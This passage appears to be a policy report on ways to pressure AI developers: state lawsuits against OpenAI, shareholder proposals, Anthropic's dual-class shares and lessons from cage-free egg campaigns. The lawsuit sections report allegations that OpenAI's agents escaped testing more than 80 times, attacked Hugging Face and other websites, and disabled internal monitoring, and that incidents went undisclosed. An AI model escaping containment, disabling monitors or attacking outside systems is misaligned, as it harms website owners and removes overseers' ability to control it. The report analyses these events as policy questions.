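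Despite the teen product, eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the states used the same outside lawyers and large identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. OpenAI replied that it had "industry-leading" protections for young people and wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

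Most of this resembles the states' earlier case against Meta, but the states added claims about the behaviour of AI agents. Iowa brought a separate count over how OpenAI tests those agents. Some of the states also want courts to restrict the development of self-improving AI unless its developers can show that it is aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Few AI safety campaigners have asked a company for more than this. A state judge hearing a case about misleading advertising may well think the request goes beyond what consumer law allows.

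### California v. OpenAI

California attorney general Rob Bonta's office opened its investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026. Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start" (Shopifreaks, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026), so he does not seem to have needed a petition to act. He served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November.

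The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on two state laws:

- **Unfair competition.** California alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, when it was deliberately removing safeguards and missing signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI never built the continuous monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework called for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).
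- **Public nuisance.** This covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta's argument is that anyone with a computer connected to the internet now has to bear the cost of protection against OpenAI's experiments.

The caption of California's complaint cites only the unfair-competition and nuisance statutes, not charity law or SB 53, and the state is not suing to enforce the 2025 MOU. The choice makes sense for Bonta because under these laws he can seek penalties and a court order without first proving that the nonprofit's directors neglected its mission. But one of the two defendants is the OpenAI Foundation, which he had relied on in the MOU to supervise safety.

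He wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices and remove the danger, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). He also wants it to return money it obtained improperly, give up any resulting profits and pay $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The size of that penalty depends on what counts as a violation. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once against both defendants, the total would be

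80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which OpenAI would hardly notice. If it instead counted a million misled Californians, the total would be $5 billion. The court order could cost OpenAI more than either, because it might slow down the training and testing of every new model.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and the safeguards it had added, and promised to keep working with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other labs' troubles have no bearing on the unfair-competition claim, which is about whether OpenAI told the truth about its own monitoring, though it may well be unfair to sue one company over an industry-wide problem.

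### What officials can force out, and what they can't

The best argument for this kind of pressure is the admission of more than 80 incidents, of which OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27, by California's count. No boycott or open letter had produced a comparable admission. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, but outsiders could not have asked about them without knowing they existed.

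Even so, Bonta's subpoena did not get him everything he wanted. California alleges that OpenAI answered with "self-serving blog posts", other public material and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents. The company had been more forthcoming a year earlier. In September 2025, less than three weeks after Bonta and his Delaware counterpart had warned OpenAI about children's safety, he said he was "encouraged" by a talk with Altman and by the company's response, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). OpenAI still needed his consent to restructure then, and he had to go to court only after he had given it.

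Lawsuits are slow. Forty-two attorneys general sued Meta in 2023, and the settlement came almost three years later, which is enough time for AI companies to train several generations of models. An investigation also doesn't require a company to stop training in the meantime. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and resumed on 1 October, the day after Bonta served his subpoena.

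Campaigners also can't control what officials do with a case. Seven of the eight states that sued in October have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), while Bonta is a Democrat. Support from both parties makes it harder for OpenAI to dismiss the pressure as partisan. But as elected officials, the attorneys general may prefer a large payment and a quick announcement to years of checking a company's test procedures. Some also seem unsure of the facts. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office wrote in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI had "released" the model behind the Hugging Face attack, when the agents had escaped from an internal test.

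The state suits concentrate on false promises to customers and harm to children, partly because consumer-protection law works best in those cases. It is much less useful against a danger that has not yet hurt anyone and that the company has openly admitted. Bonta is trying to get around this limit with a nuisance claim, which no court has yet ruled on.

Lawsuits over broken assurances could also lead companies to disclose less. Bonta used OpenAI's own reports as evidence, including its October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. A cautious lawyer might now advise an AI company to publish fewer such reports, the opposite of what safety campaigners want. Penalties for hiding incidents would counter that advice only if they harmed a company more than disclosing the incidents would.

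Campaigners still have some influence over cases they did not start. Employees who could not get OpenAI to slow down gave the states evidence to use against it. In the complaint, California quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". The eight states drew on whistleblowers to argue that OpenAI knew its products were dangerous.

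## Shareholder proposals and appeals to investors

A shareholder in an American company can ask the other shareholders to vote on a request to the board. In 2026 investors put at least ten requests about AI to a vote at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, and all failed. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) now proposes to abolish the rule behind these votes. At Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, the founders hold one special share that carries more votes than all the public's shares combined.

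### How a proposal reaches the ballot

The SEC's Rule 14a-8 requires a company to include a qualifying *shareholder proposal* in its *proxy materials*, the documents and ballot it sends out before its annual meeting, so the filer doesn't have to pay to reach other shareholders. To qualify, an investor must have held at least $2,000 of shares for three years, $15,000 for two or $25,000 for one. Some filers are pension trustees, who consider it part of their duty to savers to press companies about risks, according to *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform* from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

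A company can exclude a proposal on set grounds, for instance if the proposal pursues a personal grievance, contains false statements or deals with the company's ordinary business. To do so, the company must notify the SEC and the filer at least 80 days before it files its final proxy materials, as Mondaq's *SEC No Longer a Referee in the Shareholder Proposal Process* explains. A request to delay a particular model could easily count as ordinary business, which is one reason AI proposals tend to ask for a report or changes to board oversight.

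State law lets directors run the company, so shareholders word nearly all proposals as requests, and a board can ignore a proposal even if it wins a majority vote. Boards sometimes follow them anyway. *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026), a shareholder advocate's case for keeping the shareholder proposal rule, gives the example of proxy access, which lets large shareholders put their own candidates for director on the company's ballot. Proxy access spread from six companies to about 800.

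### The SEC's retreat

Until late 2025, a company that wanted to exclude a proposal usually asked SEC staff to confirm that they would not object, and the staff often declined. Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals in 2025, and the staff agreed to five of the exclusions, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026).

In November 2025, SEC staff stopped judging almost all companies' requests to exclude shareholder proposals in the coming proxy season. If a company declared that it had a reasonable basis for excluding a proposal, the staff would reply that they had no objection, relying only on that declaration. In August 2026 they stopped replying at all, according to the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026). A shareholder who thinks a proposal was wrongly excluded now has to go to court, which can cost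 far more than the shares needed to file one.

Alphabet tried to exclude only one proposal in 2026, and Meta didn't try to exclude any. Amazon tried to exclude seven, none of which reached a vote. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026), shareholders across the market submitted about 789 proposals, down from 951 the year before, and only about 7 per cent of those that went to a vote won a majority.

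Filers can also withdraw a proposal before a vote in return for a promise from the company. They withdrew three of the twelve proposals that Amazon tried to exclude in 2025. But a filer may also withdraw because it expects the proposal to be excluded, so a withdrawal doesn't always mean the filer won something. Such deals are probably rarer now that companies can exclude proposals without the SEC's approval and so have less reason to bargain.

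On 16 September 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8, arguing that the rule exceeds the agency's authority and intrudes on state law. State law and each company's governing documents would then determine whether shareholders could make proposals. McRitchie objects that boards can often change their bylaws without a shareholder vote. He also points out that the SEC counted savings of about $39.6 million a year, or $49,000 per proposal, but put no dollar value on the benefits.

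Shareholders who file proposals may have little protection in Delaware, where Anthropic and many other large companies are incorporated. Mondaq's *SEC to Defer to Companies Excluding Most Rule 14a-8 Shareholder Proposals* quotes an argument that a Delaware company could exclude non-binding proposals unless its own documents allow them. *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026) reports that the SEC stopped taking comments on 20 November and could vote before the 2027 meetings, although a lawsuit might pause the change.

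### Votes on AI at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta

Glass Lewis found that average support for AI proposals at the three companies fell from 21.4 per cent in 2024 to 9.8 per cent in 2025 and 7.6 per cent in 2026. Throughout those years, filers asked about harms to society such as deepfakes and discrimination, and more recently they have also asked about data centres' use of energy and water.

Every proposal in the table failed. The last column shows estimated support among shareholders other than the founders, assuming the founders cast all their votes against each proposal.

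| Ask | Named backer | Company | 2025 | 2026 | Independent support, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on meeting climate goals despite AI's energy use | Trillium Asset Management | Amazon | 20.1% | 18.4% | No extra-vote shares |
| | | Alphabet | – | 7.4% | About 18% |
| | | Meta | – | 6.9% | About 20% |
| Report on the risks of misusing outside data in AI | National Legal and Policy Center | Alphabet | 12.4% | 12.3% | About 29% |
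| | | Meta | 9.9% | 10.2% | About 30% |
| Make the board's audit committee responsible for AI | – | Alphabet | – | 3.7% | About 9% |
| Set up an AI advisory council focused on workers | – | Amazon | – | 0.001% | No extra-vote shares |

Alphabet shows how the estimates work. Its founders hold shares with ten votes each, which gives them 52.9 per cent of the voting power for less than a fifth of the company's economic value. Holders of 91.3 per cent of all votes took part in the 2026 meeting, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). If the founders used all their votes, their share of those cast was

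52.9 ÷ 91.3 = 57.9 per cent,

which left 42.1 per cent for everyone else. The data proposal won 12.3 per cent overall, so its support among everyone else was

12.3 ÷ 42.1 = 29 per cent.

Even if every shareholder except the founders had voted for the data proposal, it would have lost with 42.1 per cent. The estimate may also be too low, because some people besides the founders hold ten-vote shares. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* calculates that without any ten-vote shares, support for a separate proposal to give every share one vote would have risen from 31 to about 96 per cent. The same adjustment would put support for the data proposal at about 38 per cent.

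Excluding the founders' votes, support for the climate request was close to a fifth at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Those votes explain most of why overall support was much higher at Amazon than at the other two companies. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the boards opposed the request on the grounds that the companies already publish relevant climate information.

Founders' votes also make it harder to resubmit a proposal. A company can exclude a repeated proposal if its most recent support was below 5 per cent after one vote, 15 per cent after two or 25 per cent after three or more. The data proposal has had at least two votes at both Alphabet and Meta and fell short of 15 per cent each time, so both companies could exclude it in 2027. It would need about 59 per cent of the independent vote to reach 25 per cent at Alphabet.

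Still, most independent shareholders voted against every AI proposal in the table. Glass Lewis concluded that investors hesitate to override a board unless the filer has identified a clear problem and a sensible remedy. The audit committee proposal may have failed that test because audit committees already have heavy workloads. Investors were more willing to support proposals that asked for reports than those that asked for new structures.

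### Investors in private companies

For most of this period OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had no publicly traded shares, so outside campaigners could not buy a small stake and file a proposal. Investors in these companies had more direct leverage because they could set conditions before investing. A fund could insist on a board seat, regular safety reports or the right to withhold its next payment if the company skipped a promised test. These conditions would be legally enforceable, unlike most of the safety promises AI companies have made.

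Investors have attached conditions to their funding for purposes other than safety. SoftBank made part of its investment in OpenAI conditional on the company's restructuring. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 through notes that are converting into non-voting stock, and agreed to a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing power. A fund that demanded safety terms while others were competing to invest might have lost the chance to invest.

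OpenAI's current fundraising may give investors a better chance to make demands. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that the company is now seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from the $30 billion and at least $1.4 trillion it wanted in September, because investors showed less interest than it expected. A large fund could ask for outside testing as a condition of investing.

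### What a listing makes a company say

A company that sells shares to the American public must first file a registration statement describing its business and the main risks to it. Its officers and directors sign the document, and investors can sue over a seriously misleading statement without proving that anyone meant to deceive them.

The State of AI said in September that existential risk had until then been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, had just put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. Anthropic would soon have to decide how much of this to tell investors.

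Anthropic's S-1 filing appeared on 26 October and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the warning brief and thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety. By his reading, Anthropic also told investors it would lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to improve AI. Six weeks earlier, Amodei had called on the whole industry to slow down, and campaigners can now quote that call and the filing against each other.

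Disclosure law punishes companies only for hiding risks, so an AI developer that frankly warns investors of catastrophe has protected itself against lawsuits and can carry on as before. The law should be more useful when a company hides specific incidents. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* treated safety failures as an operational risk that grows as AI agents get more freedom, and told investors to look for serious incidents in Anthropic's filing. If a listed company concealed dozens of escapes by its agents, as California says OpenAI did, its shareholders might have grounds to sue.

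### Who controls Anthropic

The public can buy only one of Anthropic's five classes of stock. The table draws on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, and the founders personally | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
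| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | One share, held by a company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% on almost everything | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | One share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |

If every holder of Class A stock supported a safety proposal and the founders' company opposed it, the proposal would lose by 50.1 to 49.9 per cent. According to the filing, Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. The founders could give away nearly all their other stock and keep this power. It ends only when their company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, their company's votes follow the public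 vote.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to stop Anthropic from putting profit ahead of its mission. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company and include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Mowshowitz thought it looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and noted that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Campaigners trying to influence Anthropic's board would probably do better to appeal to the trustees or the founders than to collect shareholders' votes.

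New shareholders will also have to wait before they can file proposals. Someone who bought $25,000 of stock when trading began on 19 November 2026 cannot file one under Rule 14a-8 until November 2027, and someone who bought $2,000 must wait until November 2029. The SEC may have abolished the rule by then.

Investors are also unlikely to refuse to buy shares with weak voting rights. Lichtenberg reported that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, such companies have outperformed comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while technology companies with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points.

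A stock market listing gives campaigners more people to approach. Pension funds and other large investors can question Anthropic's managers in private, and savers can press those funds in turn. Bad publicity can also lower the share price, as King found with boycotts, and a lower price would matter to employees who receive stock as pay.

### OpenAI's delayed listing

OpenAI now expects to go public in the first half of 2027. On 11 September 2026, three days after Coxon's resignation, Altman told *Fortune* that "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*).

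The safety scare was probably not the only reason for the IPO delay, since OpenAI was already considering it in June. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that month that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation.

### Would more shareholder power help?

Most investors want growth, and giving them more control could make AI developers less cautious. If Anthropic's public shareholders could choose the whole board, they might replace directors who held back a profitable model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that the founders' control could protect long-term research from demands for faster returns, though it leaves decisions about safety to a small group. The votes at Alphabet and Meta support the worry that shareholder control would reduce caution. Most independent shareholders there wanted equal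 voting rights, but about 70 per cent of their votes opposed even a report on how the companies use data in AI.

Some investors have a financial reason to want caution. A pension fund that owns shares in hundreds of companies would bear much of the cost if one developer's AI attacked the other companies, while someone who owns only Anthropic stock would gain more from faster development. Campaigners have the best chance of persuading diversified funds, but low support in shareholder votes so far suggests that few of these funds are acting on their interest in caution.

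## The cage-free egg campaigns as a comparison

Animal welfare groups have filed shareholder proposals too, but they won most of their concessions from food companies by threatening the companies' brands. Since about 2015 they have persuaded more than 2,700 companies to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and over half have since stopped. Some people in AI safety want to copy the groups' method.

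### The cages and the demand

A battery cage gives each hen about as much floor space as a sheet of letter paper, according to Humane World Action Fund (2026). She can't spread her wings, perch or nest. The design goes back to 1931, when Milton Arndt, a Pennsylvania metalworker, kept 220 birds in cages and 220 outdoors and found that the caged ones ate less and laid more. In cage-free systems hens can move around inside a barn, but their lives are still far from good. The Welfare Footprint Project, a research group, estimates that switching from cages to cage-free systems cuts the time hens spend in "disabling pain" by 64 per cent.

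For years, groups asked food companies for different things. In 2011 the largest, the Humane Society of the United States, agreed with the egg industry to back a law requiring bigger, "enriched" cages. The deal collapsed in 2014 after Congress refused to pass the law. Most of the major groups then united behind a single demand, no cages at all, according to Open Philanthropy's *Why Are the US Corporate Cage-Free Campaigns Succeeding?* Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, was the campaigns' main funder, so its accounts of them are well informed but not neutral.

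Once the groups shared one demand, a company knew exactly what would end the campaign and could no longer play one group's request off against another's. This mattered because the industry had a compromise ready in enriched cages, which a coalition backed by McDonald's and General Mills largely endorsed in a March 2015 report. Six months later, McDonald's promised to go cage-free in North America.

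### From Carrefour to its competitors

The Humane League, an American animal welfare group, founded the Open Wing Alliance in 2016 to coordinate cage-free campaigns across borders. By mid-2025 the alliance had 96 member groups covering 68 countries, according to Coefficient Giving's *A Case Study on Corporate Campaigns for Farm Animal Welfare* (2025).

In September 2016 Aaron Ross, who led the alliance's corporate strategy, met executives of Carrefour, one of France's two largest retailers, at its headquarters near Paris. He asked them to switch to cage-free eggs. He said that if they refused, the alliance and its French member L214 would send protesters in chicken costumes to Carrefour's offices and shops, buy advertisements, shame the company on social media and try to make its name synonymous with animal cruelty.

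The two sides couldn't agree on a deadline at the meeting, but they kept talking, and within a few months Carrefour promised to sell only cage-free eggs in France. Open Philanthropy describes no public campaign against the company. The warning seems to have been enough, partly because L214 was well known in France and could clearly carry it out. France's other leading retailers made the same promise in the following months. The alliance then used Carrefour's pledge in Turkey, where its member group worked with the company's French offices to win a pledge from CarrefourSA, a large supermarket chain.

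The alliance wins the great majority of its pledges through private talks like these. It still has to run a public campaign now and then, or the warnings would stop working.

American groups campaigned in one food sector at a time, starting with the caterers that run canteens, then fast-food chains, food manufacturers and finally grocers. Students had already persuaded universities to go cage-free, which put pressure on campus caterers such as Aramark. Companies mostly worry about their direct competitors, so each pledge had the most influence within its own sector. Taco Bell and Wendy's followed McDonald's within months. Each pledge also made it less costly for the remaining companies to concede, since a grocer loses fewer customers over more expensive eggs if its rivals' eggs are more expensive too. By the end of 2016, the 25 largest American grocers had all promised to go cage-free, most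 of them by 2025.

### How many companies kept their promises

The best figures come from the movement. Bollard and Buckland (2025) counted companies and hens for Open Philanthropy in *Crunch time for cage-free*. Sarfas reported the Open Wing Alliance's own tally in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*. *Tactics In Practice*, Faunalytics' research review for animal advocates, covers the period after the 2025 deadline, and Vox's *The real reason all of your eggs still aren’t cage-free* (2026) gives a recent figure for the American egg supply.

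| Measure | Result | As of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with a cage-free pledge | Over 2,700 | June 2025 | Bollard and Buckland |
| Companies that had kept it | Over 1,400 | June 2025 | Bollard and Buckland |
| Share kept, deadlines up to 2024 | 92% | July 2025 | Sarfas |
| Share kept, deadlines up to 2025 | 64% | February 2026 | Faunalytics |
| American egg supply that is cage-free | About 48%, up from 6% of hens in 2015 | March 2026 | Vox; 2015 figure from Faunalytics |
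| Average time to keep a pledge, leading US restaurants and convenience stores | 6.57 years | 2025 | Faunalytics |

The 64 per cent figure hides how badly the 2025 deadline went, because it includes all the earlier pledges. Roughly 1,350 pledges were due by 2023, judging by Open Philanthropy's figures, and 1,116 were due at the end of 2025. Leaving aside the smaller number due in 2024, companies had kept about

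0.64 × (1,350 + 1,116) = 1,578 pledges.

If they include 92 per cent of the earlier group, or 1,242, the remaining 336 are about 30 per cent of the 1,116 pledges due in 2025. The average of 6.57 years also makes progress look faster than it was, because it covers only companies that finished.

Counting companies also gives a small hotel as much weight as a supermarket chain. A reader's comment on *As of July 2025, 92% of cage-free egg commitments* raised this good objection to the alliance's figure. Grocers sell more than half of American eggs and are the sector furthest behind. Costco and Trader Joe's have mostly kept their promises, but Walmart and Kroger have not.

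The grocers that fell behind blamed bird flu, prices and weak demand. Price is the least convincing of these reasons. Cage-free eggs cost about 19 cents more per dozen to produce, yet in mid-2025 a Target shop in Chicago charged $1.70 more for them. In neighbouring Michigan, which bans the sale of eggs from caged hens, Target sold cage-free eggs for $2.99, the same price as eggs from caged hens in Chicago.

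Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods also quietly removed their policies, according to *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (Ohlemeier, 2026), which carries a Humane League press release. Some multinationals kept the promise only in regions where they faced public scrutiny. Unilever reports 100 per cent cage-free eggs in Europe and North America but 7 per cent in Asia and Oceania in 2023, and has said it will drop its worldwide target, according to *Asia Left Behind* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), a release from campaigners.

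Keeping a company to its promise can take a second campaign. Ahold Delhaize, the Dutch owner of Food Lion and Stop & Shop, had promised to be cage-free by the end of 2025, but in December 2024 it moved the date to 2032. Campaigners spent about a year protesting at its headquarters near Amsterdam and bought Super Bowl advertisements in New England, where many of its shops are. In March 2026 the company kept the 2032 deadline but agreed to goals for every second year, starting with 75 per cent cage-free in 2026 and 85 per cent in 2028. It also promised annual public reports and signs in its egg aisles, according to Mercy For Animals' *Ahold Delhaize Announces Accountability Roadmap for Cage-Free Transition*. The goals and reports give campaigners a way to notice early if the company falls behind again, which they lacked the first time.

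### What a dollar bought

In *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life*, published by Rethink Priorities in 2019, Saulius Šimčikas estimated that each dollar spent on campaigns for laying hens and meat chickens between 2005 and 2018 affected 9 to 120 years of chicken life. "Affected" means that a bird spends the year in better conditions, which may still be poor.

For laying hens he multiplied the number of birds by the share of promises he expected companies to keep and by the number of years the change would last, then divided by the money spent. His main assumptions, as ranges he was 90 per cent confident in, were:

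- 240 to 390 million hens at any one time, after subtracting those he thought would have been out of cages anyway;
- companies keeping 48 to 84 per cent of their promises, measured in hens;
- an effect lasting 4 to 36 years, with a mean of 15, before a new law, a bankruptcy or something else would have ended it;
- spending of $36 million to $84 million.

Taking the middle of each range, and his mean for the years, gives

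315 million × 0.66 × 15 ÷ $60 million = 52 hen-years per dollar.

The number of years of impact is the least certain input. If the campaigns only made the change happen four years sooner than it would have anyway, the result falls to about 14.

Šimčikas left out the cost of making companies keep their promises, which has turned out to be considerable. Compassion in World Farming, one of the groups, estimated that this follow-up takes half the total effort, and including it would halve his estimate. He also left out about $25.7 million that campaigners spent on ballot measures. In a later comment on *Prioritising animal welfare over global health*, he estimated 65 years per dollar for 2019 and 2020, counting new laws as well as corporate campaigns, but he couldn't publish the calculation.

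Even the low end is impressive for a movement this small. But a donor can't use it to predict what the next dollar would do, because campaigners went after the easiest targets first.

### The Better Chicken Commitment

In 2016 animal groups drew up a more ambitious demand for chickens raised for meat, called the Better Chicken Commitment. It calls for more space, better housing, less painful slaughter, slower-growing breeds and checks by an outside auditor. The alliance has won more than 600 pledges on meat chickens. By February 2026 companies had kept only 6 per cent of the Better Chicken pledges due by 2025, and 1 per cent in North America. Three-quarters of the companies concerned had not reported any progress.

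Cost is part of the explanation. Meeting the standard raises the cost of producing chicken by 6 to 22 per cent, and slower-growing birds need more feed and land. But American producers put the extra cost of cage-free housing at 8 to 19 per cent or more, so the two demands differ less in cost than their results would suggest.

The number of parts in a pledge probably matters as much. Many British companies have given chickens more space but resisted changing the breed, which costs the most. A company can report this kind of progress for years without keeping its promise. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals* adds that cages are easier to police because a barn either has them or doesn't, whereas a shopper or a protester can't tell a slow-growing chicken from a fast-growing one.

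The comparison is a little unfair to the newer campaign, which has had less time to build up supply. Partial progress can also help a lot of animals. More than 230 million chickens already live under the European version of the standard, and the whole Dutch industry has gone beyond it. Demanding more may therefore be worthwhile even if few companies meet every demand, but campaigners should expect the most expensive part to come last and set a separate deadline for it.

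### Did laws do the work?

The Humane League counts eleven American states that restrict battery cages, and several of them also ban the sale of eggs from caged hens. A sceptic could say that these laws moved hens out of cages and that companies' promises only coincided with them.

Bollard and Buckland concede that the progress of Walmart, Kroger, Target and other laggards may be mainly due to laws in seven states. Those laws don't explain well why McDonald's, Costco and Amazon went cage-free in states where caged eggs are still legal. Šimčikas estimated in 2019 that 18 to 26 per cent of American eggs would have been cage-free without any corporate campaigns, mostly because of laws in four states. The actual share is now about 48 per cent. More states have passed laws since his estimate, so the laws' contribution is larger than his figure, but they are unlikely to account for all of the difference.

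A study of 44 countries over 13 years found that each additional cage-free pledge was associated with a rise of 0.035 percentage points in the share of hens out of cages, after controlling for legislation. If the link is causal, 100 pledges would raise a country's share by 3.5 points. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, found in 2018 that companies tended to make pledges just after campaigns and stopped making them when campaigns paused. Faunalytics regards the 44-country study as clear evidence that pledges are driving change, but cautions that case studies like Founders Pledge's can't prove cause and effect.

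It may be impossible to divide the credit exactly between laws and pledges, because each helped the other. California voters banned battery cages in 2008, which pushed egg producers to build new barns and made it easier for food companies to promise cage-free eggs. Companies that had made that promise then had less reason to oppose the next law. Similarly, California's SB 53 built on safety frameworks that many AI developers had first published voluntarily.

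Laws can slip too. Arizona's governor has delayed her state's ban by seven years, exactly as long as Ahold Delhaize's postponement.

### The case for copying the model in AI

People from both movements have argued since 2023 that AI safety groups should learn from the egg campaigns. Fewer than a thousand full-time advocates worldwide took on companies worth billions, and similar tactics had worked in other movements. At the time, AI safety had research institutes advising governments and companies, and small protest groups calling for a halt to development. It lacked organisations in between, like the Humane League, with permanent staff who would choose a company, make a limited demand and keep up the pressure until the company agreed.

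Supporters of the idea also suggested that AI safety funders could pay to borrow experienced campaigners from animal groups. AI safety was shorter of experienced campaigners than of money, and the animal groups needed funding.

The main reply was that AI campaigners didn't know precisely what to ask for. The demand "Submit your models to outside audits", for example, leaves open which audits are meant, who carries them out and which models they cover. Food companies had always been happy to say that they cared about animal welfare, but they resisted promising to meet a named cage-free standard because anyone could later show that they had failed. An AI company would presumably also choose a vague promise over a precise one, and the campaigners would have used up their leverage on a promise too vague to check.

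One suggested remedy was to ask companies to accept whatever tests a trusted outside body approved later. Chicken campaigners had done this with breeds, asking companies to promise to use whichever ones a certifier approved once research was finished, and companies had agreed. The breed requirement has since become the hardest part of the Better Chicken Commitment to enforce. Leaving the details until later makes a promise easier to win, but the company may dislike them once they are settled.

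### AI demands that meet the cage-free standard

By late 2026 the objection was weaker because campaigners and evaluators had written much better demands. The table shows whether some of these demands, and one condition set by officials, have the three qualities that made "only cage-free eggs by 2025" easy to police.

| Demand | Specific? | Dated? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework, as promised in Seoul | Yes, though less so on content | Yes, by February 2025 | Yes |
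| Have a second director who serves only on OpenAI's nonprofit board (attorneys general) | Yes | Yes, within a year | Yes |
| Publish the company's whistleblowing policy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Publish safety evaluations of new Google models on a timetable | Yes | Google was to choose the dates | Yes |
| Give embedded evaluators the access that senior risk staff have | Mostly | No | Only if evaluators can report refusals |
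| Pause if every other leading developer does | Partly | No | The promise, yes; a pause would need inspectors |
| "Pace" AI development | No | No | No |

Only the first two demands meet all three criteria, and both produced results. xAI published its overdue framework after the Midas Project pointed out the missed deadline, and OpenAI appointed its second director early. But most of the nonprofit's directors still sit on both boards. Precise demands often have this problem, because a company can meet them without doing anything more.

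The December 2025 letter from 42 attorneys general also had a deadline. Compliance with its request for outside testing could be checked, but each company could interpret the call for safeguards as it liked.

AI campaigners leave out a deadline more often than any other part of a demand. Without one, a company that hasn't acted can say it is still working on the change, as OpenAI now does about embedded evaluators. The deadline also has to be fairly close. Eggs changed little in the six or seven years some food companies took to go cage-free, but an AI developer will replace its models several times in that period.

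The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions could serve as a campaign demand with little rewriting. Campaigners could ask every frontier developer to admit at least two independent evaluators on those terms by 30 June 2027, and to let them publish a list of everything the company refused to show them. OpenAI has already given Transluce the right to report such refusals. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the closest to the full terms, so Anthropic would be the natural company to approach first, as Carrefour was in France. Campaigners could then take its answer to the other developers.

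## Environmental campaigns against technology, retail and finance companies

Environmental groups have won promises from many large companies, including some that now build AI. Several of these promises failed once they became expensive or politically awkward to keep. More recently, people living near planned data centres have made technology companies cancel projects.

### Facebook and coal

In February 2010 Greenpeace launched "Unfriend Coal", a campaign against Facebook's plan to run a data centre in Oregon on power from a utility that mostly burned coal. Later that year Facebook announced a second data centre, in North Carolina, which would rely mainly on coal and nuclear power. Greenpeace wanted the company to stop using coal by 2021, disclose its carbon footprint and lobby for clean energy, according to KQED's *Greenpeace Urges Facebook to “Unfriend Coal”* (2011).

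Greenpeace organised its campaign against Facebook on Facebook itself. Almost 500,000 people had joined its groups by the time the site passed 500 million users, or about one user in a thousand. They complained without leaving, as the defenders of GPT-4o later did. They also set a world record for the most comments in 24 hours.

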